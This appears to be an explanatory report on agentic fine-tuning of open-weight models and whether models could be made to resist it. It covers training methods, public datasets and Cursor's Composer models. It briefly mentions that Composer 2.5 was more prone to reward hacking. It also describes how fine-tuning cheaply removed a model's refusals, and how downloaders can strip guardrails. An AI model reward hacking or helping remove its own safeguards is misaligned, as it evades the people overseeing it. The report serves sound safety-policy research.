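# Agentic training data as a dual-use problem, and what it would cost to stop open models learning from it

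## What is agentic fine-tuning, and why would anyone want a model to resist it?

Agentic fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model better at carrying out tasks on its own. A language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, determine those probabilities. The developer sets the weights in a first, very long round of training on text. Later rounds are shorter, but the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

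An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and train further. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that most open-weight models are not fully open-source, because their developers hold back the training code and data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) puts downloads of one open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at more than 3 million a month.

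### Training by example and by reward

Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Training by example (supervised fine-tuning) needs prompts paired with good responses, and the trainer adjusts the weights so that the model gives those responses a higher probability. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y1, y2, y3 and so on, the quantity to bring down is

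loss = −log p(y1 | x) − log p(y2 | x, y1) − log p(y3 | x, y1, y2) − …

The loss is zero if the model already gave every token in the response a probability of 1, and it grows as the response becomes less probable. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the trainer moves the weights a small step the opposite way, then repeats with the next batch. A firm with a few thousand good replies to customers could use this process to shift a model towards its own style.

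Training by reward (reinforcement learning) needs no model answer, only a way to score attempts. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, describe the cycle for a common algorithm called GRPO. An environment, meaning a program that supplies tasks and returns results, sends the model a task. The model makes several attempts, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes the better attempts more probable. How hard the update pushes on each attempt depends on its advantage:

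advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model tries four times to repair a program and two of the repairs pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the model more likely to repeat everything it did in the two successful attempts, including actions that no human demonstrated.

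### From answering to acting

In this report, an agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and reacting to their results. If a supplier's invoice looks too high, a model that only answers questions can suggest what to check. An agent can open the purchase order, find that the supplier has billed one item twice, search the inbox for an explanation, and draft a query to the supplier. Each of these steps is a tool call, which is a structured request by the model to run a program, search, edit a file or use a service. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists the differences between the two as planning, memory and tool use. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, cited in *How to Count AIs* (2026), defines agents more broadly, in a way that would also cover a lot of older software.

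The full record of an agent's work on one task is called a trajectory. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) represents it as a sequence of triples (the model's reasoning, its action, and what it then observed) followed by a final output. Agentic fine-tuning trains a model further to act better as an agent, using either trajectories or rewards in an environment.

The line between agentic and non-agentic models is blurred because some of what makes an agent sits outside the weights. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even a plain text predictor can behave as if it had goals if a surrounding program, which engineers call scaffolding, writes the goal into each prompt and carries out the model's output. Someone who wants an agent and has only a non-agentic model can therefore write scaffolding, retrain the weights, or do both. Resistance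 to fine-tuning blocks only the retraining. If scaffolding alone produced agents as good as fine-tuned ones, there would be little reason to accept any drawbacks to get that resistance.

### Who wants models that do not act

The idea of an AI that only answers questions is older than today's language models, and the earlier literature called such a system an oracle. In 2025, the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a prominent current version, the Scientist AI, which LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is now developing. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes the goal as a "completely non-agentic" system without memory or persistent state.

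The argument is that current training methods may give models goals their developers did not intend. Imitating human text may pass on human drives, and training by reward selects for whatever earns reward, which may differ from what the designers meant. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so a capable agent with slightly wrong goals might resist correction. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues split agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and intelligence. They hold that dangerous agency needs all three. The Scientist AI is meant to keep the intelligence, have no goals and do nothing except give probabilities.

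Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn this into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor estimates how probable a statement is in a given context. Its training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no update may reward or penalize the Predictor for what its answers bring about in the world. Under stated assumptions, the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training loss, before training has favoured some over others, and C is the factor by which training could raise that share. As an invented example, if R is one in a million and C is ten, the probability is at most one in 100,000. The paper proves this bound, but it argues without proof that R and C are small.

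The guarantee covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. It does not address deliberate misuse or rule out using the Predictor as part of an agent. LawZero's public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the group is currently researching agentic extensions. In these extensions, separate, auditable code takes the actions, and a guardrail withholds any answer that looks too risky. So LawZero does not object to every agent built on its predictor, but it wants control over how such agents are built.

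### What downloading changes

None of this requires open release, and a developer could run such a predictor as a service indefinitely. The difficulty arises if someone publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that users can then switch off any filter that sits outside the model and fine-tune the model as they like, and that nobody can recall the copies. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to its closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively, it went back to the earlier version, which it could not do for users' copies of an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b.

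If a Scientist AI were published, its safety would depend on what downloaders did with it, though this is an inference from the design and nobody has tested it. Users could remove the guardrail, because it is only code around the Predictor. The C × R bound applies to the training process that the developer ran. A downloader who trained the Predictor further by rewarding it for completing tasks would add the signal that consequence-invariance forbids, and the theorem would not cover the resulting model.

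This is why there is interest in training resistance, a change made to a model before release so that later training towards a chosen target is slow or fails. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one recent method in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They first train a throwaway copy of the model on sample data from a forbidden subject and note which internal units respond most. They then go back to the original and push those units into a range where their output barely changes with their input. Gradients through such units are close to zero, so the model gets little signal from later training on the subject.

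Any such method should be judged on its durability, trainability and collateral cost, as well as on whether the block works at release. Durability is how much further training the block withstands before it stops working. Safeguards on open models have so far tended to be fragile. Trainability is how well the protected model still learns from permitted fine-tuning, compared with the same model unprotected. Collateral cost is the legitimate customization that users lose or have to pay more for.

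### Dual use

The term "dual use" comes from export control, where it covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military applications, such as a precision machine tool that can make car parts or missile parts. Governments list sensitive items and require a licence to export them, and the decision can depend on who the buyer is and what they plan to do. Biologists later applied the term to research that could protect health or help somebody make a weapon, which shifted the concern from objects to knowledge. From 2012, US policy required review of certain federally funded experiments on dangerous microbes and toxins.

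*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to large general-purpose models, which make both harmful and beneficial systems cheaper to build. Lists of controlled items are poorly suited to such models. In 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of software for automated analysis of satellite and aerial imagery, and defined that software by four technical features. General-purpose models fall outside the definition, yet one was later adapted to satellite images in a demonstration that used freely available tools.

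Agentic training data is a harder case than either precedent because it can serve both harmless and unwanted purposes, and nothing in it shows which one a user intends. An expert can often recognize a dangerous laboratory protocol by reading it, but a trajectory in which a model reconciles invoices looks the same whether the person training on it runs an accounts department or wants to turn a non-agentic model into a general agent. Regulators can check the buyer before granting an export licence, but a download page for model weights has no equivalent step.

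### The argument in four steps

The steps below give reasons to expect training resistance to have significant drawbacks. Each step is a claim that needs testing, and the later ones could be false even if the earlier ones are true.

1. *The data that makes agents is ordinary business data.* Xu and colleagues give some indirect support. Their examples of what agent records contain include drug-screening pipelines and financial valuation workflows, and they measured how much skill leaks out of such records. On 75 specialized tasks, six commercial models succeeded in 45.2% of runs unaided, in 58.1% with experts' written procedures, and in 53.9% with procedures reconstructed from the raw records alone. The models read those procedures as instructions and nobody retrained them, so the result bears on what the records contain and only indirectly on fine-tuning. The step would fail if broad autonomy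 needed training data unlike anything that companies keep.

2. *A defence acts on what the model learns and not on the trainer's purpose.* For identical data and settings this is close to a mathematical fact. The gradient depends on the weights and the batch, so a hospital and a saboteur who train on the same batch get the same update. The formal definition that Li and colleagues use reflects this: it specifies a forbidden domain and a normal domain of prompts and responses, and intention appears nowhere in it. A company that fine-tunes customers' models on its own servers is better placed. Under the defence that Huang and colleagues propose, the provider slips some plainly harmful responses in among the model's own and sees whether the customer's reward function prefers them. If it does, the provider reverses the reward. With open weights no provider stands in the loop. What remains uncertain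 is whether wanted and unwanted agentic training differ in their data, even if the trainers' motives are invisible.

3. *So the defence also blocks permitted learning.* This does not follow from the second step by logic alone, and there is a small counterexample. Henderson and colleagues trained a BERT-style model (a small, early kind of language model) so that later fine-tuning largely failed to make it identify people's gender, while it could still learn to classify their professions. There the blocked task and the permitted task were different tasks. A business that wants an agent for its invoices and a person who wants an agent for something else may both need the same underlying skill of planning, calling tools and recovering from errors. How far that skill comes apart into separable pieces is an empirical matter, and the argument depends more on it than on anything else.

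4. *So developers may refuse to use it.* Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, note that efforts to limit a model's capabilities can hinder commercial objectives, and give coding as an example: the skill is very valuable to ordinary customers and also useful for cyberattacks. Casper and colleagues likewise tie the competitiveness of safer models to how little benign ability the defence removes. But the size of the loss depends on how many users fine-tune for agentic work at all, and a nonprofit such as LawZero has less revenue at stake than a company selling models. Legal requirements could change the calculation too.

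### The missing defence

Four searches of preprints posted since mid-2025 found no method for changing a model before release so that later agentic fine-tuning is slow or fails, but searches this limited are weak evidence that none exists.

*Bait* comes closest, and its title mentions agentic reinforcement learning, but it protects a model's habit of refusing harmful requests. Huang and colleagues showed that a customer of a commercial training service could destroy that habit for as little as $20. In one experiment, a model's score on HarmBench, a test of harmful answers, rose from 0.25 to 79.20. Their defence suppresses that kind of learning but deliberately allows the model to learn benign agentic skills, which is roughly the reverse of what a publisher of non-agentic models would want. *Token Buncher* (2025) also defends against harmful training by reward. It cites preliminary evidence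 that such training readily gets past defences designed for harmful training by example. Since people train agents both ways, a block on agentic fine-tuning would have to withstand both.

Other work does target tool use. Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, remove chosen tools from a model that has already learned them. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes their tests as covering tool-dependent tasks, general benchmarks and a privacy attack, and mentions no attempt to teach the deleted tools again. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) removes knowledge and preserves normal tool use, although its subtitle includes the phrase "agentic tool unlearning". Xu and colleagues protect the records themselves by rewriting them before release. This helps a firm guard its trade secrets but has no effect on a model trained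 on other records.

Gradient sealing is the right kind of defence, but Li and colleagues tested it on hazardous technical knowledge and facts about fictitious authors, not on agentic behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested whether acting over many steps depends on internal units that a developer could find and seal in the same way without sealing much else. For now, the measured costs of training resistance come from models hardened against learning facts or losing refusals, and applying those figures to agents is an extrapolation.

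## What does the data that teaches autonomy look like, and how much is needed?

A block on agentic fine-tuning has to work against the data people use for it. Most of that data shows ordinary work, such as fixing a bug, finding a fact or dealing with a customer. This makes a defence difficult, as one detailed example shows.

### One refund, step by step

In this invented example, a shop gives a model four tools for looking up orders, searching the shop's policies, paying refunds and sending replies. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for the money back.

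| Step | What the model does | What comes back | Specific to refunds | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans to confirm the order, check the rules, pay and reply. Looks up order 4471. | Kettle £38, filter £9, delivered six days ago, paid by card | A refund starts from an order number | Breaking a goal into steps, getting the facts before acting |
| 2 | Searches the policies for goods damaged on arrival | Full refund within 30 days | The 30-day rule | Checking that an action is allowed |
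| 3 | Calls the payment tool for £38 | Error: the request timed out | Paying for the kettle and not the filter | Choosing an action, filling it in from earlier results |
| 4 | Looks up order 4471 again | No refund on record | Where the shop records refunds | Finding out what an error did before reacting to it |
| 5 | Calls the payment tool again for £38 | Refund confirmed, three to five days | The amount | Retrying |
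| 6 | Tells the customer and ends the task | Nothing | The wording of the reply | Reporting the result, knowing when to stop |

The last two columns are commentary and are not part of the record. Without its mentions of the kettle, the "general" column would apply almost as well to a model repairing a program. The tool call in step 4 is identical to the one in step 1 and counts as error recovery only because it follows a timeout.

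### Which tokens the training counts

Besides the model's own words, a trajectory contains text from elsewhere, such as the customer's message and the order record. In training by example the model reads all of this, but the loss leaves it out. Gan (2026), in *Learning to Act with Task Progress*, trains small agents for a text game about household chores with a loss of this kind:

loss = − Σ log p(y_j | everything before y_j), summed over the positions j in M

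M contains only the positions the model has to fill. The goal and the environment's replies are part of the input. If the sum also covered tool outputs, the model would be trained to make up order records and timeouts, which in real use come from the shop's own systems.

Suppose that after the timeout the model gives a probability of 0.2 to looking up the order and 0.7 to paying again. If we treat the look-up as a single token, it adds −log 0.2, or about 1.61, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, that falls to about 0.22. The model has then learned something about this shop, and probably something about timeouts in general. The loss has no separate terms for the two, so nobody can tell from it how much of each the model learned, or subtract one of them.

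### Why a filter cannot go by topic

Hazardous text is easier to filter than data that teaches autonomy. A page that explains how to make a virus spread more readily is dangerous because of the information on it, so a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) can identify it by topic without seeing any other page. Some developers have removed such pages from the data for a model's first training. The classifier will misclassify some borderline pages, since vaccine researchers write about viruses too.

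A publisher of non-agentic models would want to keep out the ability to pursue goals over many steps on any task. The refund record, whose topic is customer service, teaches a model very little of that ability. A thousand records of refunds, bug fixes and bookings might teach it a lot, because the details change from record to record while the planning, checking and stopping recur. Deleting any one of them would barely change the result. A filter that reads records one at a time will therefore miss what a defence would target, which is a property of the whole collection. This is an inference from how the training loss works, and no experiment has isolated the effect.

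Some evidence suggests that a record's subject matter is a poor guide to what it teaches. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model in one simulated world at a time, then tested it in others. Its success rate in a simulated science laboratory fell from 18.0% to 10.0% after training on household chores, which resemble laboratory tasks quite closely, but only to 13.0% after training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The researchers found that the model kept more of its ability in other worlds when the training world gave it more text to sift through at each step and required longer plans. They compared only four worlds and call the pattern indicative. If it holds, someone screening data for its effect on general ability would have to worry more about box puzzles than about realistic chores.

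The general part may not even be stated in words. Gan labelled every decision in the training data with the current subgoal (finding an object, processing it or delivering it). With 200 demonstrations, the agent completed 67.7% of new tasks with the labels and 48.0% without them. With 404 demonstrations, it completed 72.4% either way, apparently because the model could by then infer the subgoals from actions alone, such as "go to microwave 1".

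A defender could filter by form instead of topic, since tool calls and their results are easy to recognize. That would catch a lot of agentic data, but it would also catch harmless examples like the shop's refunds.

### Training with no record to inspect

Training by reward may need no demonstrations at all, because the model writes its own trajectories during training. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, give the basic update rule:

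gradient = average over trajectories of [ R(τ) × Σ ∇ log p(a_t | s_t) ]

Here s_t is everything the model has seen by step t, a_t is what it writes next, R(τ) is the score for the whole trajectory τ, and ∇ marks a gradient. The log-probabilities are the same as in the loss for training by example, but the model produced these trajectories itself, and the score weights each one.

For the refund, the environment could be a small database of orders with a payment tool that sometimes times out. The score could be 1 if the database ends up with exactly one £38 refund for order 4471, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who inspected this material before training would find a shop simulator and a few lines of code that check a table, but no text in which somebody recovers from an error. The model would produce that text during training, on the trainer's own computers.

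Some systems keep a trace of demonstration in the score. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, calculate it as

R = α × R_traj + (1 − α) × R_state − γ × P_length

R_traj measures how closely the model's tool calls match a reference sequence, R_state measures whether the database ends in the right state, and P_length penalizes needlessly long sequences. α and γ set their relative weights. Suppose α is 0.5, the length penalty is zero, and the first refund went through despite the timeout. An agent that immediately issues the refund again might match the reference sequence fairly well (0.8) but leaves two refunds in the database (0), so it scores 0.4. An agent that checks first and does everything right scores 1. Xu and colleagues tried several values of α and found that a mixture worked better than the reference sequence or the final state alone.

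Reference sequences are optional, though. Three of the five environments in the experiments by Xi and colleagues score only the outcome, as 0 or 1. A defence that could recognize agentic text would find none to examine in those environments until training was under way.

### The public supply

Anyone can download a large amount of agentic data. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) published *Toucan*, a set of 1.5 million trajectories made with real tools. They started from about 2,800 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They dropped servers that needed a password or a paid account, then those whose tools failed, and kept 495. Five language models wrote tasks for these tools, one of them also rated the tasks, and three models carried them out. A final filter removed poor trajectories, including any in which a tool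 returned a failure. That rule would have removed the refund example above because of its timeout, so Toucan may teach less about recovering from errors than its size suggests.

In *Agent Data Protocol*, Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025) instead collected existing data. They argue that agentic data is plentiful but scattered across incompatible formats. Their protocol reduces every record to actions (tool calls, code or messages) and observations (text or web pages). In this format, the refund would be five tool calls and a message. A short script then turns the records into training data for a particular agent program. They converted 13 datasets, with 1.3 million records in total.

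About nine tenths of the records in that total come from two datasets that average roughly one round of interaction per record, so they contain little multi-step action. Long records are much rarer. SWE-smith, a set of bug repairs averaging 26.8 rounds, has about 5,000. Song and colleagues trained on only a sample of the larger datasets so that these would not dominate.

Environments are also becoming cheap to make. In EnvFactory, one AI agent finds real services online to imitate, a second writes the database and tools, and a third tests them and reports errors until everything works. Xu and colleagues built 85 environments this way, with 842 tools for areas such as commerce, finance, travel and office work. They used these to produce 1,622 demonstrations and 953 reinforcement learning tasks. They also made the generated requests vaguer, because real customers leave out details the agent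 can work out.

The largest recent gains come from *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses environments that can return to any saved state. For existing software, an agent first explores to find out what it can achieve. The system then writes a user request for that outcome, resets the environment, and records an agent fulfilling the request. A program checks each result, and 30,395 trajectories passed. The team later improved the trained model further by returning some of the environments to a decision point, letting the model try alternatives, and training it to prefer the ones that led to success. Environments built once can thus support both training by example and training on outcomes.

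The tests in the table below measure different things. BFCL checks whether a model calls tools correctly, and its multi-turn part checks this over a longer conversation. SWE-bench Verified uses real bug reports from software projects, and τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

| Source | Training data | Starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
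| Xu and colleagues, Toucan | 119,300 selected trajectories | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | BFCL v3, overall | 61.7% | 70.5% |
| Song and colleagues | Mixture from 13 datasets | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2% | 40.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, EnvFactory | 1,622 demonstrations, 953 reward tasks | Qwen3-8B | BFCL v3, multi-turn | 41.3% | 49.0% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 30,395 trajectories, then preferences | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct | τ²-bench | 52.4% | 88.2% |

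In the last row, most of the gain came from demonstrations, which raised the score to 85.1% before preference training added the rest. The resulting model also beat one from the same family with 16 times as many parameters.

Training lowered some scores. On the telecom part of τ²-bench, a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 16.7% to 10.5% after training on Toucan, and Qwen3-8B fell from 21.9% to 13.2% after the EnvFactory training. The large rise on SWE-bench overstates how much the model learned about fixing bugs. Before any extra training, the same model scored 2.2% in one agent program and 10.6% in another, so part of its low starting score came from unfamiliarity with a particular program's conventions.

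### Does training in one domain improve another?

Direct tests have found far too little carry-over between tasks for training on refund tasks to make a model good at repairing programs as well. A customer who fine-tunes a model on refunds is therefore unlikely to build a general agent as a side effect.

Xi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models of 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments (a web shop, a search task, a crafting game, household chores and a grid world), then tested them in the other four. Success rates rose by between 15 and 79 points in the training environment, but by an average of only a little over 3 points in the others. Training on the search task raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate in the web shop from 28.6% to 47.1%, probably because both tasks depend on choosing good search terms. Training in the grid world lowered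 it to 10.3%. The grid world lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the model had come to depend on the list.

Liu and colleagues got less favourable results still. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on household chores raised its success at those chores by 47 points, but its success at shopping fell from 34.4% to 15.2%. Adding irrelevant text to what the model saw during training could reduce such losses, apparently because it forced the model to pick out what mattered.

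Mixing domains works better. Song and colleagues compared models trained on a single dataset with models trained on their whole mixture:

| Test | Model | Single dataset | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | Qwen3-8B | 11.0% | 16.6% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| AgentBench OS (operating-system tasks) | Qwen3-8B | 21.5% | 25.7% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.6% | 9.1% |

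On GAIA, the model had scored 7.3% with no agentic fine-tuning, so the single dataset made it considerably worse. The mixture is also bigger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But variety seems to matter in other work too. Models trained on Toucan improved on a test whose tools were mostly missing from the training data. Xi and colleagues found that a model could learn one environment after another without losing much of what it had already learned. For example, its shopping score stayed at 86% after it learned the crafting game.

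On this evidence, a firm that trains a model only on refunds gets a better refund agent and little else. General agents come from combining many kinds of ordinary work, which anybody can do with public data. This weakens one argument against training resistance, that all agentic learning is one skill, since a model can improve by 60 points at one task and barely change at another. But it supports another argument against it, because the datasets that combine to produce a general agent are individually harmless and each has its own legitimate users.

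The small carry-over may also reflect what the models already knew. Every model in these tests had already learned to follow instructions, and several could do some of the tasks before training began. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 67% in the grid world. If a model already has the general habits of planning and stopping, one more environment can teach it only the local details, and little will transfer. A model without those habits might gain far more from its first environment, but none of these experiments started with one.

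### How few examples can suffice

Teaching autonomy may take far fewer than a million trajectories. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on 78 examples. Sixty came from real requests by working developers and researchers, and 18 from changes to public software projects. Four doctoral students worked through each request with OpenAI's GPT-5, trying again until they succeeded, and kept the full record.

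Training on 78 examples raised GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench, a set of long programming and research tasks, from 45.1% to 73.5%. The same starting model reached only 47.8% after training on 10,000 examples from an existing dataset of coding agents. The 78 examples also raised the score of a smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, from 17.0% to 34.3%.

The result is less striking than it sounds. The 78 examples average 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total, though that is still under 1% of the text in Yuan and colleagues' dataset. AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and one of them closely matches the sample request that Xiao and colleagues print, for a program that plays the board game Gomoku, so the training and test data may overlap.

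The gains were modest on seven other test scores, covering customer service, programming and scientific computing, where GLM-4.5's average rose from 42.1% to 45.6% after the training. Xiao and colleagues print an average of 57.2% for the trained model, but this does not match the scores in their own table. When they removed the command-line tools that the model had used, training raised the average only from 48.7% to 50.0%.

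Other groups have reported gains from little data. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, the CodeArts Model Team (2026) scores trajectories for signs of quality, such as successful tool calls and attempts at self-correction, and keeps only the most useful stretches, even from runs that went badly overall. The team used fewer than 1,000 trajectories to train GLM-4.7 to write phone apps in ArkTS, a relatively uncommon programming language, and 61.3% of the results compiled.

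Small models can also learn from little data, within limits. Gan's agent, which has 1.7 billion parameters, finished 72.4% of new household tasks after 404 demonstrations and 76.9% after 808. The much larger model that supplied the demonstrations finished 88.1%. However, Gan's agent chooses each action from a list of allowed ones, so it cannot attempt anything impossible. A version that learned to write out its reasoning and had to compose its own actions finished only 5.0% after 404 demonstrations. It finished 48.3% when it could choose from the list, so a good part of the agent's competence came from the surrounding program.

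### Drawn out or taught?

The 78 examples probably drew out skills that GLM-4.5 already had and adapted them to long projects in a particular working environment. Xiao and colleagues describe GLM-4.5 as a model built for reasoning, coding and agentic tasks, and report that 90.6% of its tool calls succeed. Their result therefore does not show that 78 examples can turn any model into an agent, which would be alarming for a publisher of non-agentic models.

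The CodeArts team argues that a few good trajectories are enough when the model already understands code and tool use. The team does not test models that lack this understanding.

Two results come closer to that case, and they suggest different answers. In the first, a 2021 result that Gan cites, Vincent Micheli and François Fleuret trained a language model with 345 million parameters on 3,553 expert demonstrations, and it reached 95% on household tasks in the same game. A model of that size and date almost certainly had no earlier agentic training. So a few thousand examples can teach a narrow kind of agency more or less from scratch, at least in a game with a small set of moves.

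The other result shows how training by reward can fail to get started. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never succeeded in the simulated laboratory, and that extensive reward training did not change this. GRPO learns only from differences in score between attempts, so if every attempt scores 0, the model learns nothing. Training on some expert demonstrations was enough to overcome the problem. It raised the model's success rate to 18.0%, and reward training then added another 20 points. Lack of prior skill did not always prevent learning, however. The same model also started near zero at shopping, but 20 steps of reward training raised it to 34.4% without demonstrations.

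A model seems to need some initial competence before reward training helps much. In the EnvFactory experiments, reward training without demonstrations raised Qwen3-4B from 33.5% to 41.4% on multi-turn tool use, but raised the weaker Qwen3-1.7B only from 16.8% to 18.3%.

No one knows how much data a capable model would need if it has never had agentic training. A few thousand examples were enough for chores in a text game, and general office work could need many more. It could also need fewer, because a model that predicts text very well must already have a fair idea of what a competent clerk does after a payment times out, since people write about such things. If so, a predictor like the Scientist AI might be closer to GLM-4.5 than to the small model of 2021, and a modest number of trajectories might be enough to make it act on what it knows. This is a guess that an experiment could check.

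Suitable models are hard to find because developers now add agentic records well before fine-tuning. In *ZGCM-1*, for instance, the ZGCM Team (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch and mixed records of agents at work into a middle stage of training that totaled some 600 billion tokens. Many of the "starting models" in this literature may have had similar training. But the ZGCM Team released the weights from before and after that stage, so somebody could fine-tune both versions on the same few hundred trajectories and compare the results. If the earlier version lagged far behind, keeping agentic records out of a model's early training would itself offer some protection. If it quickly caught up, the model would already have learned most of what an agent needs from ordinary text, and a block on fine-tuning would have to stop it from learning from a few hundred examples.

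## Who trains models on such data today, and what would they lose?

Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with a built-in agent, is a well-documented example of agentic fine-tuning for profit. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model that plans, writes and tests software inside the editor. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Moonshot had effectively blocked agentic fine-tuning of Kimi K2.5 before releasing it, Cursor would have had to build Composer 2 some other way.

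### How Cursor made Composer 2

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes two phases of training. In the first, Cursor continued the kind of training that had produced Kimi K2.5, but mostly on code. It used passages of 32,000 tokens for most of this phase, then passages of up to 256,000 so the model could take in more of a large project at once. A short round of training by example on coding tasks followed.

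The second phase was reinforcement learning in copies of real coding sessions. The model tried each task several times, and for each attempt Cursor set up a virtual machine with a codebase and tools like those in the finished product. The model could use them to read and edit files, run commands, and search the code or the web. Cursor rewarded code that was correct, concise and well engineered, and added penalties for habits that annoy users, such as leaving a to-do list unfinished.

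The tools and penalties are specific to Cursor, but the model also had to explore unfamiliar projects, write its own tests and change no more code than necessary. Those skills would help almost any coding agent. The training data therefore mixes specific and general lessons, as in the refund example, but on a much larger scale.

The two phases depend on each other. In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave a Qwen model (from the Chinese company Alibaba) three different amounts of extra training on code, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The better a version was at predicting code, the more reward it later earned. So if a block had let Kimi K2.5 learn from plain code but not from acting, Cursor could still have done the extra training on code but would have lost most of its benefit.

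### What the training added

| Test | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figure | Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's setup | Composer 2, in Cursor's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | None | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8% | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0% | 65.1% | 73.7% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the bug-repair test that covers several programming languages, Composer 2 beats its base model, Kimi K2.5, by 8.6 points in Cursor's setup but by only 0.7 points if we use Moonshot's figure of 73.0% for the base model. Composer 2 had trained with Cursor's tools and Kimi K2.5 had not, so part of the 8.6 points probably reflects familiarity with the tools. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Composer 2 leads by 10.9 points even against Moonshot's figure.

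The largest gain, 25 points, came on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests, and the requests are short and vague. Cursor also trained for this kind of work, so the gain is weak evidence of general ability. But it is a reasonable measure of what Cursor would have lost, because its customers make similar requests.

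Reinforcement learning sometimes only makes a model more consistent at tasks it could already do occasionally. To check for this, the Cursor team tracked both the average score and the best score out of several attempts. If training had only improved consistency, the best score would have stayed about the same, but both rose. This suggests that the model learned to do some tasks it couldn't do before, and that better prompts for the original Kimi K2.5 would not have fully replaced the training.

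Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president quoted in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base model, Kimi K2.5. By that figure, Cursor used roughly three times as much compute to develop the base model further as Moonshot had used to train it.

### The product since then

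Cursor followed with Composer 2.5 in May 2026, training the same Kimi K2.5 base on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The new model scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, 85% of the compute budget went to Cursor's additional training. Cursor also warned, according to The Indian Express, that the model was more prone to reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the trainer did not intend.

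Cursor's need for other companies' models may be ending. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* puts the price at $60 billion. SpaceX had already merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. By the announcement, SpaceX and Cursor had built and released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 together, and Cursor had been training a much larger model from scratch since at least May. Cursor has told a congressional inquiry that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

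The most prominent customer for agentic fine-tuning may soon have little to lose if open models are stopped from learning from agentic data. Few other companies could follow it, because training a large model from scratch takes far more money and hardware than most have.

### A specialized coding agent for $1,300

A small team can now do a modest version of what Cursor did. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (*SERA*, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, for about $2,000, including the cost of generating the data. They estimate that adapting a model to a single codebase takes about 8,000 trajectories and $1,300.

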